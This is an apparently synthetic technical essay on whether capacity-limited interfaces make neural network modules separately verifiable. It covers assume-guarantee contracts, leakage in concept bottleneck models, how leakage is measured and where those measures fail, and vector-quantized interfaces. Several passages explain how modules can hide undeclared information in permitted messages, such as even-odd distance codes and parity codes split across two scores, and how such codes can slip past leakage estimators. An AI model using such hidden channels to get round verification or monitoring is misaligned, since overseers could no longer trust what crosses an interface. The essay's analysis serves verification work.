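# Whether Capacity-Limited Interfaces Make Neural Network Modules Separately Verifiable

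## Modules, interfaces and what separate verification requires

Modular verification is a way of checking a large system by checking its parts. An engineer divides the system into modules, establishes a property of each module alone, and applies a rule that combines the results into a statement about the whole. This is useful because the number of states in a combined system grows much faster than the number in any one part. The method depends on interfaces, the places where one module's output becomes another's input. If two modules can influence each other only through an interface, and the engineer knows which messages can cross it, the inner workings of one module can affect the other only through those messages.

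Neural networks may not meet that condition. Training determines how a network uses the numbers it passes on, and a message can carry more than its declared content, which is the content that the interface's specification assigns to it. This extra content is called leakage. Several designs try to keep leakage small by limiting how much an interface can carry. They restrict messages to a short list of symbols, add noise, reword text or cap the sending rate. How much such a limit helps depends on what separate verification requires.

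### Two modules and one byte

Suppose two trained networks drive a cart through a warehouse. Module A, the sender, reads a camera image and laser scan of the aisle ahead and sends an 8-bit message, a number from 0 to 255. Module B, the receiver, reads the same image and scan together with A's number, and sets the cart's speed. According to the specification, the number is the distance to the nearest obstacle in steps of 10 centimetres, rounded down, with 255 for 25.5 metres or more. The designer added A because B is a small network that estimates distance poorly by itself. The property to verify is that the cart never hits anything.

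Assume-guarantee reasoning splits the task. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, write its basic statement as a triple ⟨G, M, P⟩, which holds if every system that contains module M and satisfies the assumption G also satisfies the property P. For the cart, let G be the condition that the number never exceeds the true distance. The argument then runs:

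1. Check A alone, ⟨true, A, G⟩: in every situation, A's number is at or below the true distance.
2. Check B alone, ⟨G, B, P⟩: in every situation, and for every number at or below the true distance, B picks a speed from which the cart can stop in time.
3. Combine them, ⟨true, A‖B, P⟩: the cart with both modules on board never hits anything.

B can be checked without running A. If the developer retrains A, only the check on A needs repeating. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) expect the same benefit for vehicles and robots that contain large models.

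Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, write the same rule as ψ(N) ∧ ∀f. ψ(f) ⇒ Φ(W(S(f))), where N is the network, S the ordinary software around it, W a model of the physical world, ψ the contract on the network and Φ the safety of the whole system. The "∀f" matters for leakage because it requires the proof about the rest of the system to hold for every function that meets the contract, including one whose outputs contain a hidden code.

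Suppose that after training, A leaks information through the distance it sends. It sends an even number when the shelves ahead hold one customer's goods and an odd number otherwise, lowering the distance by one step where necessary. Every number still satisfies G, so if the check on B covered every permitted number in every situation, the proof that the cart hits nothing still holds.

The proof fails if B was checked on fewer inputs than the rule requires. A verifier might have tested B only with readings from a good rangefinder, which never understate the distance by half. G allows A to understate it that much, and A could use large understatements as a signal in a few rare scenes. B's behaviour on those readings would be unknown.

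For other properties, the check on A fails. Suppose the warehouse also requires that the cart's speed not depend on whose goods are on the shelves. A verifier can show that B picks the same speed for a given number, whoever owns the goods. To conclude the same about the whole cart, the verifier needs a stronger guarantee about A, that its number depends only on distance. The even-odd code violates that guarantee even though each number looks acceptable on its own, so the cart still treats customers differently although B passes its check.

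### Contracts around real networks

Daggitt and colleagues work through the example of a car on a straight road in a crosswind. The wind shifts by at most 1 unit per time step, and the position sensor errs by at most 0.25. The contract covers only the steering network. It requires that whenever the current reading x₀ and the previous reading x₁ both lie within 3.25 of the centre, the network's output lies within 1.25 of x₁ − 2x₀. From this, Daggitt and colleagues prove in four theorem provers that the car never leaves the road, however long it drives. The proof limits the output's value but not the number of bits it carries, so the output can fall anywhere in a band 2.5 wide and its decimal digits could encode a great deal. But the receiver in this case is a short set of equations, whereas B is a trained network, and a proof about B over every scene and every permitted number is far harder.

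Checks on networks tend to cover only part of the input space. In *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) proved contracts for 177 regions of the input space of networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One contract guarantees the advisory "clear of conflict" for every input within 0.28 of a given point. For 52 of the regions, they proved only that the networks would not give particular wrong advisories. There is no guarantee outside the regions, and they propose run-time guards that send the system into a fail-safe mode.

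Păsăreanu and colleagues (2023) started from the receiver instead. TaxiNet is a 24-layer network that takes a picture of an airport taxiway and estimates how far the plane is from the centre line and how far it has turned. A controller steers by those estimates and must keep the plane within 8 metres of the line and 35 degrees of its direction. Păsăreanu and colleagues left the network out, let the estimates be arbitrarily wrong, and computed the weakest assumption, which is the least restrictive condition on the estimates that still keeps the plane safe. When they sorted the estimates into 303 possible values (about 8.2 bits, close to A's byte), the computation took 82 seconds. The resulting assumption had 301 states, compared with 92,709 for the controller and plane.

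That check covers the receiver. The matching check on TaxiNet was not possible, because nobody can model the camera, the light and the weather exactly. The assumption was therefore used as a monitor that checks the estimates during operation. In a probabilistic model built from the network's errors on 11,108 images, the monitored plane never broke either of the two safety rules. But as the run gets longer, the probability that the network violates the assumption at least once tends towards 1, even for the more accurate of two versions. The safety guarantee therefore depends on the monitor and involves interruptions to the run.

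### A safe message and a true one

The TaxiNet contracts also permit false messages. The coarsest version has nine possible estimates. When the plane is between 2.7 and 8 metres to one side of the centre line and has turned more than 11.66 degrees towards that side, three of the nine are acceptable, and one of these places the plane near the centre line. This error is harmless because the controller's response is still safe. But the choice among three acceptable values can carry log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.6 bits, of information unrelated to the plane's position.

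A verifier may therefore want to show that B acts safely whatever message arrives, or that the message has the meaning its specification assigns to it. A cap on bits helps with the first. An 8-bit message has 256 possible values to test in each scene, whereas cutting an ordinary network at a layer of 768 values with 16 bits each allows 2¹²²⁸⁸ possible messages. Under a k-bit cap, a bad outcome is also at most 2ᵏ times as likely with the actual message as with one picked at random.

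The cap does not constrain what a message means. If two entries in A's code are swapped, so that 10 stands for 20 metres and 200 for 1 metre, the message is as short as before, but the cart now speeds up in front of a wall. Zheng and colleagues raise the same problem for systems that translate a network's output into symbols for a planner, where a translation error can satisfy the interface's syntax and still invalidate all the reasoning that follows. They therefore ask verifiers to show that uncertainty, spatial relations and timing are preserved across the interface, as well as checking data types.

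Requiring B to be safe for all 256 numbers in every scene would avoid the need to give the numbers a meaning, but it would also remove most of A's usefulness. B would have to recognise by itself when a large number is dangerous, and A was included because B is weak at judging distance. TaxiNet's controller also fails this requirement, since it can steer the plane off the taxiway when the estimates it receives are unrestricted. The requirement works best where the message affects efficiency or quality and B can ensure safety alone. Where safety depends on something only A can work out, somebody has to check that A's message is true.

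### The confinement problem

The idea of limiting capacity comes from computer security. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program, a "service", on confidential data. The service can harm the customer by not performing as advertised or by leaking the data to the program's owner. Lampson saw no general technical remedy for bad performance short of certifying the program, but bad performance at least shows up as wrong outputs, while a leak generally leaves no sign. The confinement problem is to run the service so that it cannot leak the data.

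Lampson gives several examples of how a service can leak data to its owner. The service can write to a file that the owner later reads. It can open and close a file to send one bit at a time to another program, which checks whether the file is locked. It can vary its use of memory and disk so that a program running at the same time can detect the machine slowing down. It can also encode data in the bill, which the owner must receive, though restricting the form of bills reduces this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits". Lampson called the bill a legitimate channel and reserved the term "covert channel" for paths that nobody intended for communication, such as the load on the machine. Usage later shifted, and Millen, in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, counts storage and timing paths as covert channels and treats unauthorized data inside a permitted message as information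 hiding.

A's byte corresponds to the bill. The even-odd code leaks information through this permitted message, while the time when A sends its number, or memory that both networks can write to, would be a covert channel. A cap on the byte does not close the covert channels, and Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. He also required a confined program to keep no memory between calls, because it could otherwise collect data and release it later.

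Lampson's full remedy was to have the customer determine in advance everything that goes into the permitted and covert channels. For the cart, trusted code would have to compute the correct number, which would make A unnecessary. Lampson also offered a less demanding alternative for customers who can accept some leakage, which is to bound the capacity of the channels.

### Measuring what a message carries

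In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) measured information in bits. A choice among N equally likely messages carries log₂ N bits, so a choice among 256 equally likely numbers carries 8 bits. If some messages are more likely than others, the measure is entropy, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x), as given in *Lecture 3*, a set of university notes on information theory (Sudan and Kim, 2006). If A sends 255 half of the time and 40 and 80 a quarter of the time each, the entropy of its message is 1.5 bits.

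Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is the entropy of X minus the entropy that remains once Y is known: I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y). Suppose the special customer's goods are on the shelves half of the time. If the last bit of A's number always correctly indicates whether they are there, the mutual information between the two is 1 bit. If the bit is correct 90 per cent of the time, both when the goods are there and when they are not, the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

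The capacity of a channel is the highest rate at which it can carry information reliably over many uses, regardless of what the sender transmits. For a noisy channel without memory, it equals the largest mutual information between input and output that any input distribution can achieve. Shannon gives the example of a teletype with 32 symbols, which carries at most 5 bits per symbol. A's one-byte channel has a capacity of 8 bits per message, or about 4.2 bits if noise flips each bit independently with probability 0.1. A cap is attractive for a safety argument because capacity stays the same as long as the channel does, even if retraining or a rare scene changes the entropy of A's messages.

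The data-processing inequality extends the limit to everything downstream. If Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y). Suppose A's memory holds a random 128-bit key unrelated to anything else B receives. After one message, B's speed setting can contain at most 8 bits of information about that key.

The condition "only through Y" fails for the aisle because B senses the aisle directly. If A computes its number from the image and scan by a fixed rule, the number adds zero bits of Shannon information to what B already has. But B may be unable to compute the number, and a single bit could switch it from one way of driving to another. A's influence on B can therefore be large even when the bound on new information about the scene is zero, because Shannon information doesn't measure the work of computing the number. There are still 256 possible messages per scene.

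None of these quantities measures meaning. Shannon called the semantic aspects of communication "irrelevant to the engineering problem". Weaver, in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver’s Introduction*, points out that a message full of meaning and one that is pure nonsense can contain exactly the same amount of information.

### Where the modules come from

The cart's designer chose the cut between A and B before training. Networks also have built-in segments, such as layers, attention heads or the "experts" of a mixture-of-experts model, each of which handles different inputs. Researchers have also tried to divide trained networks into parts by pruning, which removes the units a given part does not need. None of these segments is automatically the kind of module that verification requires. Daggitt and colleagues treat the whole network as indivisible because, they argue, its internal numbers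 have no readable meaning that could guide a split.

In *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a classifier can be split into one part per class under three conditions. The recombined parts may disagree with the original on at most 10 per cent of the inputs closest to a change of class, no two parts may overlap by more than half, and each part must drop at least 30 per cent of the units. A small BERT language model that sorts encyclopedia entries into 14 classes passed, with 5.2 per cent disagreement and a largest overlap of 36 per cent. The same kind of model failed on a four-class news task, where disagreement reached 21 per cent. Two image classifiers, ResNet-34 and DeiT-small, failed in every configuration. Another pruning method kept disagreement on the encyclopedia task down to 1 per cent, but its 14 parts were nearly identical,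 overlapping by 99 per cent.

Lee and colleagues conclude that language models divide into parts and vision models do not. Success on one of two language tasks is weak evidence for such a general contrast, and a failed search does not prove that no division exists. Their parts also exchange no messages, since each reads the whole input and a final step picks the highest score. The results are still evidence against the idea that ordinary training produces clean boundaries that a verifier only has to find. A designer who wants modules has to impose the interface and train the network around it. Even then, undeclared information can cross the interface, as it does in concept bottleneck models, whose middle layer should hold only concepts that people have named.

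## How trained interfaces carry undeclared information, and how well it can be measured

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network split into two parts. The first part, the sender, reads an input such as a photograph of a skin lesion and gives a score between 0 and 1 to each concept on a list, for example "dots" or "streaks". The second part, the receiver, uses those scores to predict whether the lesion is a melanoma. The declared content of each score is whether one concept is present. A doctor can compare the scores with the photograph, overwrite a wrong one and have the receiver predict again. Researchers call this an intervention.

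Leakage is easier to study in concept bottleneck models than in most networks because the training data usually include the true value of every concept, so researchers can compare the information a score carries with the information it should carry. The design also applies beyond medical images. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) treats a system as a concept bottleneck model if a language model answers a fixed set of questions, with a probability for each answer, and a rule turns the answers into an action.

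### How a score carries more than "yes"

Suppose the sender gives "streaks" a score of 0.73. Any score above 0.5 means yes, so 0.91 would also mean yes, but the receiver gets the number itself and can respond differently to the two scores. With two decimal places, about fifty scores mean yes, and the choice among them can carry up to log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits. A 32-bit floating-point number between 0 and 1 has about 2³⁰ possible values, so it could carry about 30 bits.

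*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could go wrong in a hospital. A model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts covers. Training can then lead the sender to encode signs of spread in the tumour grade score. A doctor who corrects the grade also overwrites those signs, and the recommendation changes for reasons unrelated to grade.

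Whether a sender learns to use a hidden code depends largely on how it and the receiver are trained. Joint training optimizes both parts together to minimize λL_c + L_y, where L_c is the error on the concepts, L_y is the error on the final answer, and λ sets the weight of the concepts. The L_y term rewards the sender for anything that helps the receiver, including a hidden code.

For a lesion that has streaks, the usual loss for yes-or-no concepts is −ln p at a score of p, so lowering the score from 0.95 to 0.73 raises the concept loss by 0.26. If the lower score lets the receiver go from a coin flip about the answer to near certainty, the task loss falls by almost 0.69. The total loss therefore falls when the concept loss has weight λ = 1, but rises when λ = 5, because the weighted concept loss then increases by 1.32. The sender could still reduce the total loss at λ = 5 by signalling with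 0.90 instead of 0.73, which raises the weighted concept loss by only 0.27, as long as the receiver learns to tell 0.90 from 0.95.

The experiments by Parisini and colleagues are consistent with this. Leakage fell as they raised λ, but it levelled off above zero. At λ of about 10 or more, training favoured the concepts so heavily that the models learned the task poorly or leaked more. Raising λ also helped less when the scores were logits, which are unbounded and so leave more room for a code than probabilities do.

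A verifier who checks only the accuracy of each module can miss undeclared information passing between them. Parisini and colleagues compared two jointly trained models on the same artificial task, one passing probabilities and the other logits. The model passing probabilities got 99.3 per cent of the concepts and 99.0 per cent of the answers right, and the model passing logits got 99.5 and 99.1 per cent. The researchers then replaced every probability and logit with the true concept value. The receiver trained on probabilities did as well as one trained on true values from the start. The receiver trained on logits did 30 percentage points worse, because it had come to depend on something in the logits other than the concepts.

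### Sequential and hard training

Sequential training does not reward the sender for leaking information to the receiver. The designer trains the sender on the concept labels alone, freezes it, and then trains the receiver on its scores. But the scores can still leak information because they vary with the image. If the sender scores blurred pictures lower, and blurred pictures come mostly from a clinic that sees more melanomas, the receiver can learn to treat a score of 0.73 as a sign that the picture came from that clinic.

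In independent training, the receiver learns from the true concept values instead, so the two parts have no opportunity to develop a prearranged code. Parisini and colleagues call a model hard if it combines independent training with rounding, so that each concept crosses the interface as a 0 or a 1. In *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026) rate joint training best for task accuracy and independent training best for concept accuracy. They think sequential training combines the drawbacks of both.

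Parisini and colleagues say that hard models have no leakage by definition, and the values they measured for such models did not differ significantly from zero. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Mahinpei and colleagues that found leakage, though weaker, even with hard concepts. The disagreement may come from how the receiver is trained. If the sender wrongly reports streaks more often on malignant lesions than on harmless ones, its 0s and 1s carry information about the answer beyond what the true concept provides. A receiver trained on those 0s and 1s can learn to use this pattern, while one trained on the true values is not exposed to it during training. Rounding therefore shrinks the message but does not by itself keep undeclared information out of it.

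### Two measures of leakage

Parisini and colleagues define two scores. Let cᵢ be the true value of concept i, ĉᵢ the sender's score for it, and y the correct answer. Concept-task leakage is the extra information that the score carries about the answer, as a share of the answer's entropy:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

Interconcept leakage is the extra information that two scores carry about each other:

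ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

Both lie between 0 and 1, and a model's overall scores are averages over its concepts and over pairs of concepts.

In one task that Parisini and colleagues also use, the answer is yes if at least one of two concepts is present. Suppose each concept is present half of the time, independently of the other. The answer is then yes three quarters of the time and has an entropy of 0.81 bits, of which the true value of the first concept provides 0.31. Suppose also that the sender scores the first concept 0.9 when it is present, 0.3 when only the second is present, and 0.1 when neither is. Rounding the score always gives the first concept's correct value. But when the first concept is absent, 0.3 and 0.1 also distinguish yes from no, so the score alone determines the answer and carries all 0.81 bits. CTL for the first concept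 is (0.81 − 0.31)/0.81, or about 0.62. If the second concept's score is an exact 0 or 1, its CTL is zero and the average for the two concepts is 0.31.

The first score also carries half a bit of information about the second concept, although the two concepts are independent. The two scores have entropies of 1.5 bits and 1 bit, so ICL is 0.5/√1.5, or about 0.41.

Makonnen and colleagues use a different measure, I(y; ĉ | c), which is the information that all the scores together add about the answer when all the true concepts are already known. In the example this is zero, because the true concepts together determine the answer. Their measure counts information from outside the concept list, while CTL also counts information that belongs to another concept on the list. Neither measure detects every false message. If a sender reported each of the two concepts under the other's name, CTL, ICL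 and the measure of Makonnen and colleagues would all be zero, and only a check of concept accuracy would reveal the swap.

CTL has some predictive value. Across eight datasets, Parisini and colleagues measured how much accuracy models lost to leakage when true concept values replaced their scores. This loss had correlations of 0.49 to 0.84 with CTL and 0.41 to 0.86 with ICL.

### Measured leakage by architecture

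Skirzyński and colleagues applied both measures to four architectures on a synthetic task. The models sorted pictures of cartoon robots into two types using features such as head shape, mouth and feet. The correct label depended on whether the feet were pointy or flat. The twelve concepts given to the models included only six specific foot shapes, and four other shapes appeared only in the test, so the concept list was incomplete, as such lists usually are.

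The standard concept bottleneck model (CBM) in this experiment had a receiver trained on true concept values. A concept embedding model (CEM) passes a vector for each concept instead of a single score. A probabilistic model (ProbCBM) represents each concept as a random vector. An energy-based model (ECBM) trains concept detection and final-answer prediction together. The last column below comes from a separate test, in which Skirzyński and colleagues fed each model its own concept answers, rounded to yes or no. Rounding doesn't change any of these answers, so a drop in accuracy means the model had relied on something other than the answers themselves.

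| Architecture | CTL | ICL | Change in accuracy with own rounded answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 0.0523 | 0.0124 | 0.0 |
| CEM | 0.0982 | 0.0240 | −18.0 |
| ProbCBM | 0.1084 | 0.0414 | −17.7 |
| ECBM | 0.0017 | 0.0000 | −6.0 |

The leakage values come from a single training run, or seed, so small differences between them mean little. The accuracy changes are averages over ten seeds and cover only the robots the researchers intervened on.

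ECBM's CTL score is close to zero because, before any intervention, ECBM predicts the answer from an internal encoding of the image instead of from its concept scores. CTL examines only the concept scores, so it misses information that takes the other path, and the low result doesn't show that the concepts are free of undeclared information. When an intervention forces ECBM to use the concepts, its accuracy drops. A measurement at an interface is useful to a verifier only if everything that reaches the receiver passes through that interface. Lampson's covert channels violate this condition.

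In the standard CBM, by contrast, the scores carry some extra information about the answer, but rounding them does not reduce performance, so the receiver makes no measurable use of that information. If a developer later retrained the receiver on the scores, it could learn to use the extra information, even though the sender had not changed since passing its check.

When software chose or labelled the concepts, losses in the rounding test rose for some architectures and fell for others. With three such concept lists, a CBM designed for automatic labels lost 5 to 11 points, and ECBM lost 40 to 45. The loss fell to about 4 or 5 points for CEM and to between 14 and 17 for ProbCBM. On photographs of 25 bird species, a model with automatically labelled concepts reached 84.8 per cent accuracy, but correcting every concept to its true value reduced this to 44.5 per cent. The bird result also comes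 from one seed.

### Whether there was a bottleneck at all

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training objective. The objective requires each concept Cⱼ to be recoverable from Zⱼ, the part of the message assigned to it, which means making the mutual information I(Zⱼ; Cⱼ) large. It does not require Zⱼ to exclude other information, so Zⱼ could encode the entire input and still meet the objective perfectly.

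To fix this, they add a penalty on I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ), the information the message carries about the input X once the concept is known. If this quantity is zero, the message depends on the input only through the concept. In practice, a second small predictor estimates the message from the true concept, and training pulls the message towards that estimate. For a yes-or-no concept, the targets are fixed at +3 and −3, and the penalty becomes the squared distance from the target. They call the rounding in hard models an ad hoc bottleneck and present the penalty as the principled version.

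The penalty may be better for interpretability, but a verifier has reasons to prefer rounding. Training balances the penalty against two other terms in the loss, so it may not reach zero. The penalty is also averaged over the training data, so the sender can depart from the targets on rare inputs with little increase in the loss. Rounding is a line of ordinary code that applies to every input, however the sender was trained.

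The argument also applies to checking a sender. An accuracy test cannot replace the guarantee that the cart's sender transmits a message that depends only on distance, because the sender would pass the test even with its even-odd code.

### The defence of leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that removing all leakage makes these models impractical. If the concept list omits information the task needs, a receiver that sees only clean concepts cannot supply it. On a bird-identification task with just 22 concepts, an independently trained model without leakage identified 47.6 per cent of the birds correctly, while a hybrid model that also passed 500 unlabelled numbers identified 73.3 per cent. The two models recognized the concepts about equally well.

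Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The extra part of the message must supply information about the answer that the concepts lack, and the information about each concept must be in a known place, so that an intervention can change it without destroying the rest. Training can encourage this by adding a loss on the receiver's answers when true values replace all the concept scores. With a heavy weight on this loss, the hybrid model responded well to interventions. Its largest weights also closely matched those of the model without leakage. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five largest weights for each bird species, while two copies of the model without leakage, trained from different seeds, shared 4.5.

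The results are good evidence that leakage need not spoil interventions, and they weaken the claim that every leaky model is uninterpretable. But they do not make the modules separately verifiable, because the similarity of the largest weights does not limit the effect that 500 further inputs can have together, or on a rare picture. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that safety concerns are legitimate, in particular that a model may exploit accidental patterns in its data, and does not try to refute them.

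The hybrid design can still help a verifier because it puts the extra information in a known place. A designer can declare the 500 numbers as a second part of the interface, of unknown meaning. The check on the receiver must then cover every value they can take, or the designer must restrict them. Checking every value is infeasible for 500 unrestricted 32-bit numbers but may be feasible for a few bits, with some loss of accuracy. This is a reason to limit leakage where eliminating it would reduce accuracy too much.

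### Why a low measurement cannot certify an interface

A low leakage measurement may not justify accepting a trained interface without such limits, partly because the published measures cover only particular kinds of information. CTL measures information about the answer, and ICL measures information shared between concepts. If the cart's sender marks one customer's goods with even numbers, and the correct speed does not depend on the customer, both measures can miss the code completely.

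CTL and ICL also examine scores one or two at a time. Suppose a sender transmits one hidden bit through two scores. It makes the last digit of one score odd or even at random, then gives the last digit of the other the same parity if the bit is 1 and the opposite parity if it is 0. If the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, neither score alone carries any information about it, and the two digits' parities are independent of each other. A receiver that reads both digits recovers the bit every time.

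Even when a verifier knows what to look for, an estimator can miss information that its decoder cannot extract. Skirzyński and colleagues showed this with the concept embedding model by training two simple decoders to tell pointy feet from flat ones using the same embeddings. The decoder trained on robots with foot shapes missing from the model's training was right at least 99 per cent of the time in all four runs. The decoder trained on the original training robots scored 90, 58, 30 and 48 per cent on the new shapes, where guessing would give about 50. A verifier with only the second decoder would have concluded in most runs that the embeddings did not contain the information.

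The measure used by Makonnen and colleagues also depends on the choice of decoder. They train one classifier to predict the answer from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true concepts and the scores together. Their estimate of leakage is the first classifier's average log loss minus the second's. An imperfect first classifier raises the estimate and an imperfect second one lowers it, so the estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true leakage. In tests on synthetic data with known settings, estimates usually fell when the true leakage fell, but they varied with the type of classifier. Some estimates were negative, although true leakage cannot be negative.

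Moreau and colleagues include an estimate of CTL in the loss, so that the sender learns to lower it, and report a large reduction in measured leakage. Because their estimate treats each concept separately, the sender can lower it either by removing the extra information or by moving that information into combinations of scores that the estimate does not cover. The estimate used in training is therefore a poor choice for the final check.

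Better decoders will not remove the problem. McAllester and Stratos (2020) prove in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that a lower bound on mutual information computed from N samples cannot exceed roughly log N if it must hold with high confidence for every distribution. If messages are spread evenly over far more than N² values, N samples will almost certainly contain no repeats (as in the birthday problem), and they will look much the same whether there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible messages or 2¹⁰⁰⁰. A method that must never overstate the information has to allow for the smaller number. With a million samples, log₂ N is about 20 bits, so even with a constant factor of two, such a method could confirm only a few tens of bits through an interface that carries thousands.

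That theorem limits proofs that leakage is large, but a certificate needs proof that leakage is small. Samples alone cannot prove this either if the scores are unrestricted. Suppose 10,000 test images yield 10,000 different scores. The data look the same whether the scores are unrelated to the customer or the receiver holds a lookup table that matches each score to a customer's name. An estimator can rule out the table only by assuming something about the code, for example that neighbouring scores have similar meanings. A sender and receiver trained together may use a code that violates this assumption, and steganography in text also relies on codes that violate an observer's assumptions.

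A limit built into the interface gives an upper bound on the information a message can carry, and it needs no samples. If code outside the networks rounds each of 27 concepts to 0 or 1, the message can carry at most 27 bits, whatever the networks have learned and whatever decoder the receiver uses. But the bound counts declared content and leakage together.

Once the message is this small, measurement can tighten the bound. Skirzyński and colleagues also built a task in which a sender reports whether each of the 27 rows, columns and blocks of a Sudoku board is valid. Its yes-or-no answers were right 97.5 per cent of the time on sharp images and 92.3 per cent on coarse ones. If only these answers cross the interface, the sender can convey undeclared information only through wrong answers, and an answer that is wrong with probability e can hide at most −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) bits.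 Over 27 answers, the average is at most 4.6 bits per board for sharp images and 10.6 for coarse ones. These limits apply to boards like those in the test, and on a rare board unlike them, a sender could still use all 27 bits as a code.

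## Discrete and quantized interfaces

A discrete interface allows only messages from a fixed list. Rounding a concept score to 0 or 1 is the smallest example. If the list has M entries, each use of the interface carries at most log₂ M bits. To see why, let X be everything the sender knows, including its memory and its weights, and let Y be the message. The message carries I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) bits about X. Since H(Y|X) cannot be negative, this is at most H(Y), the entropy of the message. The largest possible value of H(Y) is log₂ M, which occurs when all M messages are equally likely.

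The limit holds whatever the networks have learned, as long as ordinary code outside them blocks every message not on the list. It also limits behaviour directly, since the receiver can respond in at most M different ways if the scene, the receiver's memory and any random numbers it uses stay the same.

### Lower precision leaves a wide channel

The width of an interface varies greatly with its design, and the table compares four interfaces. A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which a language model reads and writes. The vector that a language model passes from one layer to the next has a typical size of 4,096 numbers.

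| Interface | Calculation | Bits per use |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 entries at 16 bits each | 4,096 × 16 | 65,536 |
| 4,096 entries at 4 bits each | 4,096 × 4 | 16,384 |
| One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 | log₂ 100,000 | about 17 |
| Eight slots with 256 codes each | 8 × log₂ 256 | 64 |

Lower precision is useful only together with a much shorter message. Reducing a 4,096-entry vector from 16 bits per entry to 4 removes three quarters of its capacity but still leaves 2¹⁶³⁸⁴ possible messages. At one bit per entry, the vector could still carry up to 250 freely chosen tokens. To limit the message to 64 bits at 4-bit precision, a designer would have to send only 16 entries.

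Coarser rounding would not stop the warehouse cart's even-odd code either, and each false reading would be off by a larger amount. Developers often store a network's weights at 4 bits to save memory, but this does not limit how much information an interface can carry unless they also round the activations, which are the numbers the network computes from each input.

### How vector quantization works

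Vector quantization narrows an interface much further. It replaces a whole vector, or a large piece of one, with an entry from a codebook, a finite list of vectors that the interface may transmit. *Discrete-Valued Neural Communication* (Liu, Lamb and colleagues, 2021) applies it to the links between modules. The method cuts the sender's output into G segments, replaces each segment with the nearest of L vectors in a shared codebook, and joins the results into the message. There are Lᴳ possible messages, so each carries at most G log₂ L bits. With eight segments and 256 codes, the limit is 64 bits, even if the receiver gets a vector of 4,096 numbers.

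Suppose a codebook has the entries (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and the sender outputs the segment (0.8, 0.3). The nearest entry is (1, 0), at a squared distance of 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.13, so the interface passes on (1, 0), or just its position in the list, which takes 2 bits. The receiver would get the same message if the sender output (0.9, −0.2).

This replacement makes training harder. Networks learn from gradients, which measure how the loss changes when an output moves slightly. A slight move away from (0.8, 0.3) does not change which entry is nearest, so the gradient is zero and the sender learns nothing from the task. The usual solution is the straight-through estimator, which computes the gradient at (1, 0), the value the receiver read, and applies it to (0.8, 0.3) as if the replacement had not happened.

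Two more terms in the loss keep the sender's outputs close to the codebook:

L = L_task + (1/G) Σᵢ ( ‖sg(sᵢ) − eᵢ‖² + β‖sᵢ − sg(eᵢ)‖² )

Here sᵢ is a segment, eᵢ is the codebook entry nearest to it, and sg ("stop-gradient") treats the value in brackets as a constant during training. The codebook loss, ‖sg(sᵢ) − eᵢ‖², moves only the codebook entry, pulling (1, 0) towards (0.8, 0.3). The commitment loss, β‖sᵢ − sg(eᵢ)‖², moves only the sender, pulling its output towards (1, 0). Liu and colleagues set β to 0.25, which makes the pull on the sender weaker than the pull on the codebook entry.

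The bound depends only on the lookup at run time, not on these losses. But a deployed system can still contain code written for training. Implementations commonly compute the straight-through step as s + (e − s), which equals e in exact arithmetic. In floating-point arithmetic, the result can differ from e in its last digits by an amount that depends on s, so a receiver that gets this sum can get undeclared information about the original vector. Sending only the entry's position in the codebook avoids this problem, as long as the codebook stays frozen after training.

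### Codebooks inside language models

*Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) adds codebooks, each with 10,000 vectors by default, to existing language models and then trains the models further. The network replaces an activation with the sum of the k codebook vectors most similar to it in direction. Order doesn't affect a sum, so the number of possible messages is the number of ways to choose k vectors from 10,000. Specifying a message therefore takes 14 bits when k is 1, 91 bits when k is 8 and 804 bits when k is 100.

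Tamkin and colleagues' largest model had 410 million parameters and 24 layers, each with 16 attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, while the MLP processes each token's vector separately. Tamkin and colleagues measured how often the model correctly predicted the next token of Wikipedia text. The bit counts in the table follow from the default codebook size.

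| Codebooks | Bits per layer and token | Accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | no codebook limit | 50.5 |
| Every attention head, 64 codes | about 8,900 | 48.4 |
| Every attention head, 8 codes | about 1,460 | 46.7 |
| Every MLP, 100 codes | about 800 | 42.5 |

An unrestricted model with 160 million parameters reached 46.8 per cent accuracy. Using eight codes per head therefore reduced accuracy about as much as shrinking the model by 60 per cent. Searching for matching codes also roughly halved the model's speed, even with a fast search algorithm. In a one-layer model trained on children's stories, by contrast, an MLP codebook with a hundred codes did not reduce accuracy.

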